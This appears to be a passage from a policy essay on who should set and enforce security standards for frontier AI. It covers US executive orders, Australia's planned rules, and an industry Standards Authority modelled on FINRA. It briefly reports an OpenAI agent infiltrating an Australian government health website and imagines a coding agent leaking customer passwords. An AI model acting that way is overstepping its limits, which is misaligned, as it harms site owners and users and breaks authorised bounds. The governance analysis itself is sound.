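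Verification can fail even with that leverage. Independent researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to check compliance with the card rules missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses received certificates.

Government-led regimes have also had problems. The office responsible for the health privacy rules at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. The chemical security programme went more than a decade without updating its cyber guidance, and then Congress let its legal authority expire in 2023. A federal programme that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used services it hadn't approved.

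A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer companies to supervise, so 60 investigators could be plenty. Hiring people with the right skills would be harder, because the companies they inspect would also want to hire them.

The evidence is clearest on self-assessment. US health providers and defence contractors used to vouch for their own compliance, and audits later found widespread failures. Some defence contractors hadn't even set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Governments led both regimes, so these failures support independent checks but don't count against industry leadership. An industry consortium with good auditors could achieve more than a regulator that relies only on self-assessment.

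### Voluntary schemes in the United States

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. It develops best practices and lets members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Mitch and colleagues think the industry could build on it, but say no existing body has the scale a certification regime would need.

An executive order on 2 June 2026 began the government's scheme for testing models' hacking abilities. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process. The process must include a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models meet it. NIST is among the agencies consulted, according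 to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

Developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release, but summaries of the executive order differ on which release this means. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* says it is the release to other trusted partners, while The American Bazaar says it is the public release. If The American Bazaar is right, partners could already be using a model while the government is still testing it.

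Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline and began talks on what to do next. Thirty days is long enough for many capability tests, since Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations in two or three days. It is much too short for audits that can uncover selective reporting, because those take months.

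As with any private test set, outsiders cannot easily check the classified benchmark for mistakes. The scheme fits RAND's self-regulation category rather than its authorisation model because, although the government does the testing, the White House stressed that the scheme does not create a licence or mandatory clearance.

The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories, a broader group than the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. It also reports that the accord is legally unenforceable, though President Trump called it morally binding. A company that broke its promises under the accord would therefore risk only its reputation.

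### Binding rules in Australia and the United States

Australia has moved towards RAND's first model. On 10 November 2026, its government announced plans for mandatory standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to:

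- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the standards change.

The government made the announcement on the day it released recommendations from a review of a breach by an OpenAI agent. The agent had infiltrated a government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting deadlines for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents involving agents.

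A notification deadline like the 72 hours in RAND's model could make a large difference. By Parnes' count, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, 28 times as long. However, the 72 hours start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents would have nothing to report.

Piper Alderman points out that the announcement doesn't include limited-use protections, which restrict how authorities can use what a company tells them about an incident. Without them, companies may fear that an honest report will be used to punish them. The review does recommend exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Australia hasn't published draft legislation, a start date or thresholds for deciding which models the law would cover, so it is too early to say whether the coding agent's maker would have to comply.

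California may act sooner than Congress. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a report commissioned by the state's governor that proposes mandatory standards, independent monitors in laboratories and emergency shutdown orders. The report also proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

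The main proposals in Congress are a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal floor for AI legislation, and a new SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues think federal legislation is still possible within a few months, but they consider the prospects grim.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

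The model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. FINRA's power comes largely from the law, which requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. An AI authority that companies could leave at any time would lack the main source of FINRA's power.

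The companies originally wanted federal oversight too. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order did not get enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 attributes this to public opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved.

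In the proposal 李 describes, the authority would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors.

These functions address two problems. Companies' test scores and incident counts are still hard to compare, and buyers have little evidence of which auditors are competent.

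The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself. NIST's centre, which was still called CAISI at the time of the report, already tests frontier models, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up. Some want the authority to run additional tests. A second tester could catch the first one's mistakes, but a developer might try to use whichever result suited it better. The two organisations could reduce that risk by publishing both results and explaining any large difference.

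Membership is also unsettled. The authority would set the thresholds that determine which models need evaluation. The planners expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out would limit the early benefits, because a criminal who couldn't misuse a certified coding agent could switch to an uncertified one.

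Former officials from both parties are under discussion for leadership roles, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises NIST's centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, are possible scientific advisers. The working group had not approached everyone on the list.

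Barnes and Christiano have relevant expertise, but both could have conflicts of interest, because METR might need the authority's accreditation and OpenAI would need the authority's approval. Barring advisers from decisions about their own organisations would help, though it could exclude some of the best-qualified people from important decisions.

### Speed and expertise against self-interest

Supporters of industry leadership can argue that government is too slow. NIST still hasn't finished its security overlays for AI agents, and Australia's law has no start date. Companies can also change a test as soon as they find that their models have become too capable for it.

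The leading laboratories have had the Frontier Model Forum since at least 2024, but there is still no agreed pass mark for hijacking tests. The companies can move quickly, but they may not agree quickly on a rule that could delay their own products.

Expertise is a better argument for letting developers set the standard. They know which controls interfere with training and which ones engineers would work around. Mitch and colleagues add that companies that help write the rules may take them more seriously, instead of doing the minimum needed to pass. But a standard can draw on expertise without developers having the final say. UK AISI, a government body, runs some of the most demanding cyber tests, and a regulator could take technical advice from developers while making the decisions itself.

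Developers' self-interest can affect what a standard leaves out. A 2019 federal review found that the electricity industry's cyber rules didn't fully cover the practices that a leading standards organisation recommended. AI companies would face similar temptations, and outsiders would find some omissions hard to notice. For example, a consortium could set a strict limit on prompt injection but allow only ten attempts per scenario in testing, which would hide most of the danger that a persistent attacker poses.

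Critics have also questioned whether the people meant to check AI companies can speak freely. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks claims that several safety groups privately agreed with a statement attacking Anthropic but wouldn't sign it for fear of losing relationships or future funding. Hashim and colleagues quote the claim, but it is hard to verify because the groups are anonymous, and Hendrycks signed the statement himself. If he is right, a consortium would need to ensure that companies can't threaten the income of the auditors who assess them. Stan notes that Bill Gates has said self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

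A good reply is that a company that spends an extra month on security may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so a common standard lets each company be more careful. This concern was part of the reason for common rules in several of the industries that RAND studied. But a common standard solves the problem only if the main rivals take part, and the authority's three planners can't make Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer join.

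### Smaller and open-weight developers

A standard can keep out competitors even if its authors mean well. Many small American firms say that the security rules for defence contractors are a serious barrier to entering the defence market. In AI, even a basic audit could cost more than a five-person company earns in a year. Duties that increase with a model's capability would help, since most small companies don't train frontier models.

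Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, can't keep the weights secret, shut down a user's session or require everyone to keep the safeguards switched on. Every open-weight model could therefore fail a standard written for hosted products, regardless of what the model can do.

Open weights carry real risks because nobody can recall them once they are published. But a weak open model isn't dangerous just because its developer lacks a monitoring team. It would be fairer to test what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards, and to impose strict requirements only above a set level of capability. The consortium would also need to give open-weight developers a say in setting that level.

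Competition law is another reason to include them. In 1980, US makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to their actions, even though the vote concerned a safety code. An AI consortium would face similar accusations if three companies that mainly sell access to closed models wrote rules that open-weight models couldn't meet.

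Under antitrust law, agreements between AI developers on how to test models are easier to defend than agreements on when to release them. If rivals agree to delay their best models, customers have fewer to choose from, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. Developers could reduce the legal risk by publishing their reasons, letting outsiders vote and leaving each release decision to the individual developer. That last safeguard would also weaken the standard, because a developer could release a model that failed the tests. A law authorising joint safety measures would avoid this trade-off.

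### What happens when a founder fails

The Standards Authority's enforcement powers are still unknown. Without legal backing, it would probably have to rely on bad publicity and the loss of a certificate. Mitch and colleagues warn that this works only if a consortium is willing to announce failures, and that the prospect of being named could discourage companies from joining.

The authority's first serious test might come when one of its founders fails certification. Suppose OpenAI's newest coding agent leaks customers' passwords during certification, a week before its planned release. The authority could refuse the certificate and explain why, but OpenAI could resign and release the agent on schedule. By contrast, a brokerage firm that resigned from FINRA would generally have to stop dealing with the public.

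If a few large customers, such as banks and cloud providers, agreed in advance to buy only certified agents, OpenAI would lose sales by resigning. That agreement would do less to protect people who aren't customers, like the owners of a website that an agent attacks during testing, because they have no contract to cancel.

The electricity industry's arrangement deals with both problems. The companies' experts draft the rules, but a public regulator has to approve them and can penalise any firm that ignores them, including firms that didn't want to take part. For AI, the regulator would also need the power to add requirements the industry left out, because approving a weak draft would only make a weak standard compulsory.
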